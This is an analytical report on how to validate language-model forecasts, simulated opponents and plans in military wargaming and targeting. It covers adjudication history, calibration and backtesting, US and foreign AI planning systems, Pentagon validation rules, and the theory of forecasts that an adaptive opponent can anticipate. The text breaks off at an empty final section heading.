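# Validating AI-generated strategic forecasts when the adversary adapts to them

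## Background: wargames, language models and what it means to check a forecast

A military staff expects an attack across one of two bridges and has one reserve brigade to place. An officer gives the intelligence reports to a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to prompts, and asks where the attack will come. The reply names the northern bridge, with a probability of 70 per cent, and gives a page of reasons. This is a strategic forecast, a statement of what an opponent will do or how a conflict will develop, ideally with a probability. The staff needs good reason to believe the forecast before using it to place the brigade.

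The page of reasons is weak evidence for the forecast, since the same model will usually write an equally fluent page for the southern bridge if asked. A record of past forecasts would be better evidence. But the opposing commander wants to attack where the defenders do not expect it, and may be able to work out what they expect. Armies have studied this kind of opponent for two centuries, mostly through wargames.

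### Wargames and their umpires

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences, without using real forces. No single definition is generally accepted. The working definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) focuses on the players, whose decisions shape events and are shaped by them in turn. A wargame may use a computer simulation of combat to work out who wins each battle, but under this definition the simulation alone is not a wargame.

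The modern wargame began in Prussia. In 1812 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented the king with a wargame built into a cabinet, with porcelain tiles for terrain. His son, a junior officer, turned it into something an army could use, and in 1824 the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, saw the son's version and recommended it to the whole army. Players wrote orders and handed them to an umpire, who moved the pieces as real troops might have carried the orders out, showed each side only what it could have seen, and worked out casualties with dice and tables. The game was called Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". Over the following decades the rules grew complicated and few officers would learn them, so umpires became scarce. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting an experienced officer decide the outcomes.

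That dispute continues today in debates over adjudication, which means deciding what results from the players' moves, whether by rules, by an umpire or by a computer. In rigid adjudication, predetermined rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpire decides using professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules and lets the umpire overrule them. Rules are consistent but cover only what their designer foresaw. An umpire can handle any situation, but the result will reflect whatever biases the umpire has.

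Language models can now umpire wargames, and the choice of adjudication method matters for them too. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), language models ruled twice on 378 player actions from nine scripted games, with the dice rolls held fixed so that only the ruling could vary. The repeat run changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. A judge that starts from a rulebook number is likely to be steadier, so the notable result is the size of the gap. The games concerned an AI security incident rather than a battle, and the experiment measured how often a judge disagreed with itself, not whether its rulings were correct.

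How much an inconsistent umpire matters depends on the game's purpose. In a teaching game, an umpire may change the results to help the players learn. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield described an example in *War Room*, the online journal of the US Army War College. Students played a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Faculty decided the large battles and a language model supplied the losses, which at one point were about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades. Faculty also adjusted outcomes so that students had to deal with particular problems, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is sensible in teaching, but it means the 70 per cent figure is not evidence of likely losses in a real invasion.

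Wargamers use exploratory games to look for possibilities that nobody had considered, and analytical games to compare options closely enough to inform a decision. The two types overlap, and the British handbook classes both as "analytical". The most common military type is probably the course-of-action wargame, in which a staff compares candidate plans, called courses of action, by playing each one against the opponent's likely responses before the commander chooses. Serious analysis requires repeated games. *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming* (Compton, 2019) describes Pentagon studies that lasted about six months and used up to five purpose-built game systems, all rigidly adjudicated, for as many as 20 to 30 games. Compton contrasts these with the BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table", whose participants leave enthusiastic but cannot name anything new they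 learned.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns its staffs that wargames are not predictive. A game can show that an outcome is plausible, but not that it is probable. Human games are slow and expensive enough that few people were tempted to treat their results as probabilities. But a language model can play a thousand games overnight, and if a country's north falls in 700 of them, it is very natural to read that as a 70% probability.

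### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model generates text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the prompt and the text generated so far, selects one, adds it and repeats. Training on a very large body of text sets these probabilities, and further training on human ratings and problems with checkable answers adjusts them. Many current models use the same process to generate long intermediate reasoning before the answer.

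The model produced the "70 per cent" in the staff's reply in the same way, as text that fits what comes before it, and not by counting the outcomes of past river crossings. It may still be a good estimate, but that has to be checked. The staff could also ask the model the same question fifty times and count how many replies name the northern bridge, or have it play both commanders in fifty games and count how many include an attack there. These three methods can give different numbers, so a briefing that contains a probability should state which method produced it.

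What a language model does in a game depends largely on the role its prompt sets up. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024), a survey, lists player, enemy character, assistant, game master, designer and analyst of play. In military use, the roles that matter most are player, opponent, adviser, umpire and plan writer, and the same model can fill all of them. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a system named Snow Globe works. To create a player, the software sends the model a history of the game so far, a written persona and a question: "What action or actions do you take in response?" Each side gets its own incomplete history, so the sides can keep secrets from each other. For a team, the software collects an answer from each member and has a designated leader combine them. For an umpire, it gathers every player's proposed actions and asks the model what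 happens.

The same paper describes hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as the key to making such games work. The games need a source of events that no player set out to cause, but in a forecast an invented event is a mistake.

### Four kinds of output

A staff can get at least four things from a language model: a forecast of an event, a simulated opponent, a recommended plan and an exploratory scenario. These often appear in one document, in the same confident prose, but being right means something different for each.

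The simplest kind of forecast is of an event, such as an attack at the northern bridge, which either happens or does not. If the forecast gives that attack a 70 per cent probability, a single outcome cannot show whether the probability was right, since an attack in the south would also have been unsurprising. Testing the probability therefore requires many forecasts.

A simulated opponent stands in for the other commander and responds to whatever the staff tries, so it has to behave as that commander would in situations that mostly will never occur. It should also make the commander's mistakes, because an opponent that plays too well is misleading. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Military Simulations*, considered rule-based models of commanders and concluded that in most cases nobody can check them against "the real system",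 even in principle. One can only ask whether they are logical, internally consistent and faithful to what experts know. Davis also doubted the experts, because they describe a rational process in interviews but fall back on very simple patterns when tired and short of time, and most have never faced the situations in question. A language model has no hand-written rules, but much of its training text about command is this kind of expert testimony.

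Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional would. In a matrix game, players argue for why their actions should succeed. Cohen's reason is that human players, like the people who run real wars, hold grudges, have favourites and forget things, while a language model draws on more information than any of them. Cohen argues from experience of wargaming rather than from a test, but identifies the right standard, which is how closely a model resembles a particular kind of human being, not how skilled it is.

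A recommended plan is right if it does better than the alternatives would have done. Suppose that with the brigade at the northern bridge, the defenders hold 90 per cent of the time against an attack there and 20 per cent of the time against an attack in the south. With the brigade midway, they hold 65 per cent of the time in either case. If the true probability of a northern attack is 70 per cent, moving north gives a 69 per cent chance of holding (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20), slightly better than staying midway. If it is 60 per cent, moving north gives 62 per cent, and the staff should keep the brigade midway. Moving north is the better choice only if the probability is above about 64 per cent. A plan can therefore be bad even if the forecast behind it named the right bridge, or good even if the forecast named the wrong one. The staff can try only one of the two plans in the war, and only once,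 so they can't observe how the other would have done.

Exploratory scenarios have to meet a looser standard. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, distinguished predictive models, which experiments can check, from exploratory models, which they cannot. Running an exploratory model shows where a set of assumptions leads. That can be useful, but any argument that the result is relevant to the real world has to come from outside the model. The thousand overnight games are exploratory unless someone has shown separately that the simulated commanders behave like the real ones.

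In wargaming, covering a wide range of possibilities matters more than predicting accurately. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that officers at the US Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. This is impressive evidence for wargaming but almost worthless as evidence for forecasting, because it gives no way to determine which of the many games anyone should have believed beforehand.

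A model that predicts badly may still have legitimate uses. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, listed six, including bookkeeping, training and stimulating thought. The most interesting for a staff is the a fortiori argument. A RAND colleague of Hodges defended the combat simulation JANUS by arguing that its conditions were more favorable to exotic new weapons than real combat would be, so a weapon that failed in JANUS should be rejected. Success in JANUS did not show that a weapon would work in combat. Similarly, a plan that loses to a clumsy simulated opponent would presumably lose to a capable one, but beating the clumsy opponent is not evidence that the plan is good.

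### Validation, verification, calibration and backtests

Validation means finding out how accurately a model represents the real world for one stated use. The War College's umpire, for example, may be good enough for a seminar but useless for deciding where to place a brigade. Davis added that validation should include a judgement of how much confidence to place in the result, meaning how much one would bet on it. He also distinguished explaining events from predicting them. A model may explain a battle very well afterwards, when everyone knows the weather and how hard the troops fought, but be no use for predicting it the day before. Language models are strong at explanation, so it is easy to mistake that strength for an ability to predict. The next section covers the Pentagon's formal instruction on validation.

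Verification is the narrower task of checking that a program does what its designer intended. For a conventional simulation, this means reviewing the logic and the code. A language model does not implement a theory of the opposing commander that a designer wrote down, so there is little to verify except the surrounding software, such as whether the prompt contained the current order of battle and whether each side saw only its own history.

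A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance occur. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If attackers choose the northern bridge half the time, a forecaster who always answers "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the staff predict any particular attack. Calibration also takes many forecasts to establish. The staff's decision changes between 60 and 70 per cent, and distinguishing those two probabilities takes about 170 independent forecasts by the usual sample-size arithmetic (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power). No staff has 170 comparable attacks by the same opponent, so in practice it has to pool forecasts from different wars and commanders and assume that the model is about equally good at all of them.

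The past is the obvious source of so many cases. In a backtest, a forecaster answers questions about past events using only what was known beforehand. Bankes counted this as a form of experiment, in which the modeler sets the inputs to the historical situation and checks whether the model gives the historical outcome. Backtesting a language model has an extra difficulty, temporal leakage, in which knowledge of the outcome reaches the forecaster and inflates its score. The training text contains histories of most famous campaigns, and removing the names and dates from a question may not hide which campaign it describes.

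In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) called validation relatively straightforward where theory is settled and data are reliable. Bankes cited digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions as great successes. But Hodges judged the central combat models to be almost entirely unvalidated, and thought that most would stay that way.

### An opponent who can react

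All these methods assume that the model does not change the thing it models. Air flows over a wing in the same way whatever the engineers predicted, so yesterday's test is good evidence about tomorrow's flight. An opponent, however, may react to what the staff does with a forecast. If the staff moves its brigade to the northern bridge and enemy scouts see it, the attack may come in the south, where the defenders now hold 20 per cent of the time instead of 65. The forecast would then be self-negating, meaning that it fails because someone acted on it. This is a case of reflexivity, in which a forecast changes the event it is about because people react to it (a later section gives the mathematics). The opponent may not even need scouts. The War College seminars described in *War Room* ended up using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, commercial products that an opponent might also query, and the organisers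 worried that even unclassified games could reveal patterns in how American officers think. Even if the staff managed to collect its 170 past cases without leakage and found the model perfectly calibrated, that result might not hold for the current opponent, who might react to the model's forecast as the commanders in those cases never could.

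## Military use and the official rules for checking models

American military staffs now use language models to draft plans, play enemy leaders and help choose targets. Officials and contractors talk fairly freely about what the models do and how fast, but they have published far less about how often the models are right. The evidence is also uneven, since some systems are still being planned, others have been used in an exercise or two, and one has been used in a war.

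### Announced systems

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has set up a GenWar Lab that uses language models in wargames in two ways. In the tabletop version, language models play advisers and enemy leaders, and human players can ask them questions and make requests. The lab hopes to run hundreds of these games in days and then look for patterns in the results. The other version, GenWar Sim, connects a language model to AFSIM, a military simulation framework that uses physics-based models. A player describes an action in ordinary English, the language model translates it into a form AFSIM can run, and AFSIM calculates what happens. The lab also plans to add AI players that propose and test their own moves.

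GenWar Sim sensibly leaves physical questions, such as whether a missile can reach a ship, to AFSIM, and an analyst can trace how AFSIM arrived at its answer. If the language model only translates orders, a player can catch its mistakes by comparing the order given with the order executed. But AFSIM cannot determine whether the enemy commander would fire the missile at all. A human player or a language model makes that choice, and accurate physics does not correct a bad one. APL's announcement reports no test of its simulated leaders against the behaviour of real ones.

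The Air Force wants something similar on a larger scale. In November 2025 it asked industry for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame and can play against each other, against humans or alongside them. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's Studies and Analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that it would use AI on both sides of its games. Niewood thinks the tools that explore courses of action for the American side work equally well for the enemy side, and also suggested that simulated personas of commanders might help games represent the fog of war, which the Air Force does not really know how to do.

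It is doubtful that such a tool works "equally well" for both sides. For the American side, it is useful if it suggests an option that the planners had missed, because they can then examine the option themselves. For the enemy side, the option also has to be one that this particular enemy would choose. Niewood accepted that adversaries may think differently, and said that the Air Force was working with intelligence agencies on the problem. At the same event, David Deptula, a retired general, said that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could watch. He offered this as a reason to simulate Chinese decisions more carefully, but it also means that nobody can check such a simulation against a recent record of Chinese commanders at war.

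### Experiments and exercises

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, described an early experiment from the US Army's research laboratory. A commander supplies the mission as text and images, and a language model with military doctrine in its prompt returns candidate courses of action within seconds, for the commander to correct or approve. Goecks and Waytowich played the plans out in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II and compared them with the results of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The language model produced sound plans more quickly. Playing a plan out is a better test than asking officers whether it looks good. What it measures, though, is how the plan does against the forces in that game, and nothing in the comparison depended on an enemy working out the plan in advance. (The Marine Corps has held a tournament against an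 AI opponent, which a later section covers.)

Thunderforge is a larger effort, led by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system would draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. Scale AI, the contractor, said Microsoft was providing language models and the arms company Anduril was connecting Scale's work to its simulation software. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command would use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* described the project as being at an early stage and reported that the command tried some of the functions in a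 tabletop exercise in June 2025.

By October 2026, Thunderforge's agents were in use across Indo-Pacific and European Commands, according to a Breaking Defense item relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. The item also reported that in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output at least as good.

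This is the nearest thing to a public test result for Thunderforge, but the evidence is limited. The item appeared alongside publicity for an eBook by Scale AI, which sells the system, and it does not identify the research organisation, the number of teams or the people who judged quality. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that offers the eBook, describes the result as a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". But mission analysis is only an early part of planning, in which a staff works out what its orders require before it has any courses of action to compare. Even if the result holds up, it does not show whether Thunderforge's automated wargames correctly predict an enemy's responses, which is the function that most needs checking.

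In the Army War College seminars described earlier, faculty checked the language model's results and could adjust them. This protects the students, but the adjustments cannot be used to measure how often the model was wrong, because teachers may change a result to improve the lesson rather than to correct an error.

### Daily planning at US Forces Japan

The most informative account by a user comes from Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) covers live campaign planning, mostly on classified networks. The planners used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and targeting, and also tried models from OpenAI and others. The models summarised, drafted and reorganised material, and proposed descriptions of the headquarters' purpose.

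Each description was orderly and defensible, but each failed somewhere, usually because it favoured one of the command's roles over another. After examining these failures, the planners concluded that no single description would fit and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions. They could discard many descriptions because generating a new one took almost no effort.

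Denzel's check therefore relied on criticism by experienced people, which seems to have worked for this problem. It didn't measure accuracy, and Denzel doesn't claim it did. He argues that a campaign design can only be plausible given its assumptions and that nobody can prove it correct in advance, partly because adversaries adapt. The question in Japan was also about the American headquarters itself, so answering it didn't require predicting an enemy's moves. More worryingly, he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

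### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The United States used the same platform in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many analysts would have been working in parallel. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

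Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the official account in May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) reports more than 50,000 Maven users, a fourfold increase, and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. It describes the gain in targeting speed as "days into seconds" in one place and says the time to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours in another, though these may refer to different steps. The statement gives no accuracy figure and does not mention Claude, but it says that the war is validating the department's approach "in real time" and that the question is no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to three million users.

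Usage and speed do not count as validation under this report's definition or the Pentagon's own instruction. The most recent public accuracy figures that Kane and Chaudhry could cite date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The system may well have improved since then. Those evaluations measured object recognition, a different task from the one Claude is said to have performed. Recognition can be checked against a right answer, because an object either is a missile launcher or is not. A priority list is harder to check because it is closer to a recommended plan.

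Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved its value, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He said models help analysts search data faster but cannot yet replace their judgement. This is one official's opinion, given on a conference panel, but it gives some reason to doubt that success in target recognition, the easier task, means intelligence analysis has been solved too.

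Observing a deployed system can still show who uses the model, for which step and how often, and which safeguards apply before anyone acts on an output. American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. An observer could find out whether analysts perform those steps and how long they spend on each. Kane and Chaudhry fear that the pace of the campaign left too little time for these steps.

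Accuracy is much harder to observe. A strike record shows that a bomb hit a building, but somebody has to establish independently what was inside. The record omits targets that the system failed to nominate, so it cannot be used to count misses. Even a well-known error may reveal little about the model. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

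Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody, inside or outside the programme, knows how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct. As outsiders, they are not well placed to know what classified files contain. It is more certain that the official testimony to Congress included no such figure. The public may also be getting less information than before. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon has since renamed its AI office, and that experts have urged it to release the kind of information the old office used to supply.

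The model has probably changed too. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May. By September it was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). What Central Command learned about Claude's strengths and weaknesses during the war is at best indirect evidence about a replacement.

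### NATO and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, its operational headquarters. The announcement described uses such as combining intelligence, targeting and planning, but gave no accuracy results. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has commissioned research on AI aids for operational-level planning. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes this research as part of a project on command and control at "machine speed".

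Chinese researchers have also published some work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download, into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The group reported that ChatBIT performed well compared with other models, but did not explain how it had defined performance or whether the army had put the tool into service. In October 2025 Reuters reported a claim from Xi'an Technological University that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Like the American figures, this measures speed. Published papers are also a poor guide to what either country's military does in secret.

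### What DoD Instruction 5000.61 requires

The Pentagon has a general rule for checking models, DoD Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*. It took effect in September 2024 and replaced a version from 2009. It covers models and simulations that support the department's processes, products and decisions, and defines a model broadly as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process.

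The instruction never mentions AI, so how it applies to language models is partly a matter of interpretation. A language model that plays a Chinese admiral seems to meet the definition of a model because it represents an entity. One that writes the first draft of a plan does not represent anything in particular, so it probably falls outside the definition. The 70 per cent forecast for the northern bridge is harder to classify, because a staff could call it either a simulation of the opposing commander or simply advice.

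For anything that does count, the instruction requires verification and validation throughout the model's life, followed by accreditation. Accreditation officially certifies that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, and it does not carry over to other uses. The user has to define the purpose by specifying the class of problem, how they will apply the model, and the kind of output it will give. "Support for operational planning" would be too vague. "Estimating where this opponent will cross this river, from fifty simulated games, as a percentage for each bridge" would be closer.

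The minimum documentation falls into three groups:

- **Context:** who did the checking and when, the version of the model, the intended use, the criteria for acceptance, the activities performed, and the sources and dates of the data.
- **Verification and validation:** what the checkers did and found, with the model's capabilities, limitations, assumptions and risks for the intended use.
- **Accreditation:** the assessment and its results, the person or body with authority to decide, and the decision.

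Military Standard 3022 provides templates for these documents, which practitioners should use where practicable. The instruction also lets the amount of work vary with the importance and risk of the decision, which is reasonable because a classroom exercise needs less scrutiny than a war plan.

A commercial language model fits these forms badly. Its developer may not disclose all the training data, so the user cannot fully list or date the sources. Without those dates, a tester cannot tell which past wars the training data covers. The vendor may also replace the model every few months, while a conventional combat simulation may stay the same for years. After a replacement, the documents would describe a model that the staff no longer uses, and the new version can behave differently on the same prompt.

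The instruction is permissive about uncertainty. It says that practitioners should assess a model's maturity and the confidence that past checks justify. It adds that uncertainty quantification can estimate how uncertain a model's results are, whether from inherent variability or lack of knowledge, and refers the reader to a separate guide for methods. The difference between these two causes is very important for simulated opponents. Suppose the staff runs fifty games and the enemy attacks in the north in 35 of them. The usual 95 per cent margin on that 70 per cent is about 13 percentage points either way. With a thousand games it shrinks to about 3 points. But this margin reflects only the model's variability. If the staff does not know how the real commander thinks, running more games will not reduce that ignorance, but the narrower margin will make the forecast look better supported.

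The instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence agency, the final validation authority for representations of "non-U.S. forces and capabilities". The DIA decides whether the enemy in a model is accurate enough for the stated purpose, while the user's own accreditation authority still decides whether to use the model. This is a sensible safeguard against a command that models the enemy it would prefer to fight. It is less clear whether the quoted phrase covers an adversary's intentions. The range of a Chinese missile is plainly a capability, but a strict reader might say that the text does not cover whether a Chinese commander would risk firing it.

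Even if it does, the DIA would need something to compare the simulated commander with. The instruction calls this a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. Test firings can provide a referent for a missile. For a commander who has never fought a major war, the available material is mostly doctrine, exercises, speeches and expert opinion. Much of the public material is probably also in the language model's training text. If the simulated commander's decisions match published Chinese doctrine, that may therefore show only that the doctrine was in the training text.

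The instruction has no provision for an opponent who reacts to a model's output. It defines validation in terms of accuracy for a stated use, without allowing for the possibility that using the model changes the real world. Repeating the validation throughout the model's life helps if an enemy changes slowly, for instance by buying new aircraft, but it helps less if the enemy changes its plan next week because its scouts saw the brigade move. A staff could usefully record in the required list of assumptions that the forecast holds only while the enemy cannot infer it, but the instruction neither requires this nor provides a way to test the assumption.

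### Testing rules written for AI

Three months later, in December 2024, the Department of Defense issued a manual specifically for AI. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoD Manual 5000.101, sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks marked "tank". As issued, it explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning. The department promised to update the manual when testing procedures for them mature.

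The manual has several features that the general instruction lacks. Testers must keep an independent set of test cases that the developers never see, which protects against a model that has learned the answers. Programmes must look for data drift, a change over time in the data a system encounters, and plan to re-evaluate systems as the threat changes. Live-fire testing must include attempts to poison an AI system's data, evade the system, extract information from it and interrogate it with queries.

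An opponent who queries a model to learn what the staff will expect is fairly close to the opponent in this report, but the manual treats that opponent as an attacker on the system. A language model could resist every such attack and still give a forecast that the opponent defeats by watching where the brigade goes. Simply extending the manual to generative AI would therefore leave part of the problem unaddressed.

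A companion manual from the same month covers the validation of simulations used in operational and live-fire tests, and a guidebook on testing AI during development followed in February 2025. Since then, policy has mostly aimed at faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires leading models to be adopted within 30 days of release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Instruction 5000.61 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive it.

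The same commentary describes a shortage of testing staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an AI evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three by August 2026. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 called for standard testing methods but did not direct money to the work. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and argues in the article for more funding of evaluation, but the staff cuts and missed deadlines are matters of record.

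A staff officer who hears that a model is "accredited" should ask what it is accredited for, because people also use the word for the security authorisation that officials must give before a program can run on a military network. That process can take 12 to 18 months, and it establishes whether the software endangers the network, not whether it gives good advice. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to speed up the security check while keeping the evaluation of capability separate and compulsory.

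Outside the Pentagon, the usual proposal is better benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a decision tool without such tests to a fighter jet without flight tests. Benchmarks can show whether a model understands logistics or reads a map correctly, and a model that fails a good one should not advance. But a fixed set of questions will miss failures that occur when an enemy learns the model's patterns and acts differently.

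### The GAO review of wargaming

The Pentagon already had trouble keeping track of its wargaming work before language models began to enter it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's wargaming in *Defense Analysis* (2023). Its auditors analysed data on wargames from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, before language models became widely available. They also read the Pentagon's guidance, interviewed officials and watched games, including a Navy logistics game with more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations.

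The GAO's auditors identified 13 common principles that military organisations use to guide the quality of their wargames. They also found that wargame data was kept in separate systems that did not share it, that organisations did not tell each other about upcoming games, and that none of the services had standard education or qualifications for wargamers. The GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with them all. Three have been implemented and seven remain open.

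The three closed GAO recommendations concern wargaming staff. The Navy has set qualifications for the directors, developers and analysts of wargames, secured intelligence support for the teams that play the enemy, and started a two-week introductory course in 2026. The Air Force and the Space Force have established education standards. As of December 2025, the Army and the Marine Corps had not updated the GAO on their standards, and the Pentagon had not reported progress on its assessment of who provides its wargames or on a common calendar.

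None of the ten recommendations is to compare the results of past games with what later happened. The third is the most relevant to validation. It is to create a department-wide way to share wargame data, with standards for reporting it. This matters because testing whether a language model plays an enemy as well as a trained human team would require records of many human games in a common form, including the moves and the reasons for them. The Pentagon responded to that recommendation by funding a study, but as of December 2025 it had not updated the GAO on the study's status.

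## Theory: forecasts that an opponent can anticipate

In the 1920s, new statistical methods made many economists eager to forecast the economy. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they were bound to fail, because reflexivity spoils any economic forecast authoritative enough for people to act on. He thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

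One of his examples was a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty and can either ride to Dover or get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Moriarty doesn't need a published forecast to anticipate Holmes, only to reason as well as he does, which makes the chase a closer model of war than an economic forecast is.

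Game theory offers a solution. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, a 1935 article by Morgenstern on perfect foresight led the mathematician Eduard Čech to show him John von Neumann's 1928 article on games. Morgenstern and von Neumann went on to create game theory, and Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* credits the Holmes stories with a part in it. Their answer is that Holmes should choose his station at random, with carefully chosen odds. Moriarty can then reproduce every step of Holmes's reasoning and still not know where he will get off. Choosing among moves at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. It protects Holmes, but it also means that the best possible forecast of his behaviour gives only the odds for each of the two stations.

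### Public forecasts that still come true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, gave a more hopeful answer to Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody reacts to, from public ones, which can alter events. They asked whether a public prediction could account for the reaction to it and still be right.

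Suppose that 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll. A published forecast makes some supporters complacent, and the candidate loses a quarter of a point for every point the forecast is above 50 per cent. A pollster who publishes the private figure of 60 will see a result of 57.5 and look wrong. If the pollster publishes 58 instead, the candidate loses 2 points and the result matches the forecast of 58.

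In symbols, the result is R(P), where P is the published forecast and the function R describes how people react to it. A correct public forecast satisfies P = R(P), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. Simon's argument that one must exist is easy to draw. Take a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 100 along the bottom and the result from 0 to 100 up the side. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, forecast and result are equal. The curve of reactions starts somewhere on the left edge, which lies above the diagonal except at the corner, and ends somewhere on the right edge, which lies below it except at the corner. Anyone who draws the curve without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal. (For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job.)

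The argument assumes only that the result stays within limits, as a percentage does, and that R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

It shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is a separate problem. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know all of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half the voters ignore the poll, the correct figure is about 58.9 instead of 58. The pollster therefore also has to forecast how far the public will believe the poll, which may be harder than forecasting the vote.

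Economists have also disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that when a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would usually have been correct.

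The most damaging objection for military forecasts concerns continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. This seems too strong for elections. Each voter makes a discrete choice, but voters change their minds at different points, so the total for a large electorate moves almost smoothly. Palacio-Vera's model relies on the same effect, since its "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, are each too small to affect the total. An opposing commander is also a sort of hermit, but there is only one, and that commander's change of mind moves the whole attack.

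### Two bridges and a backtest

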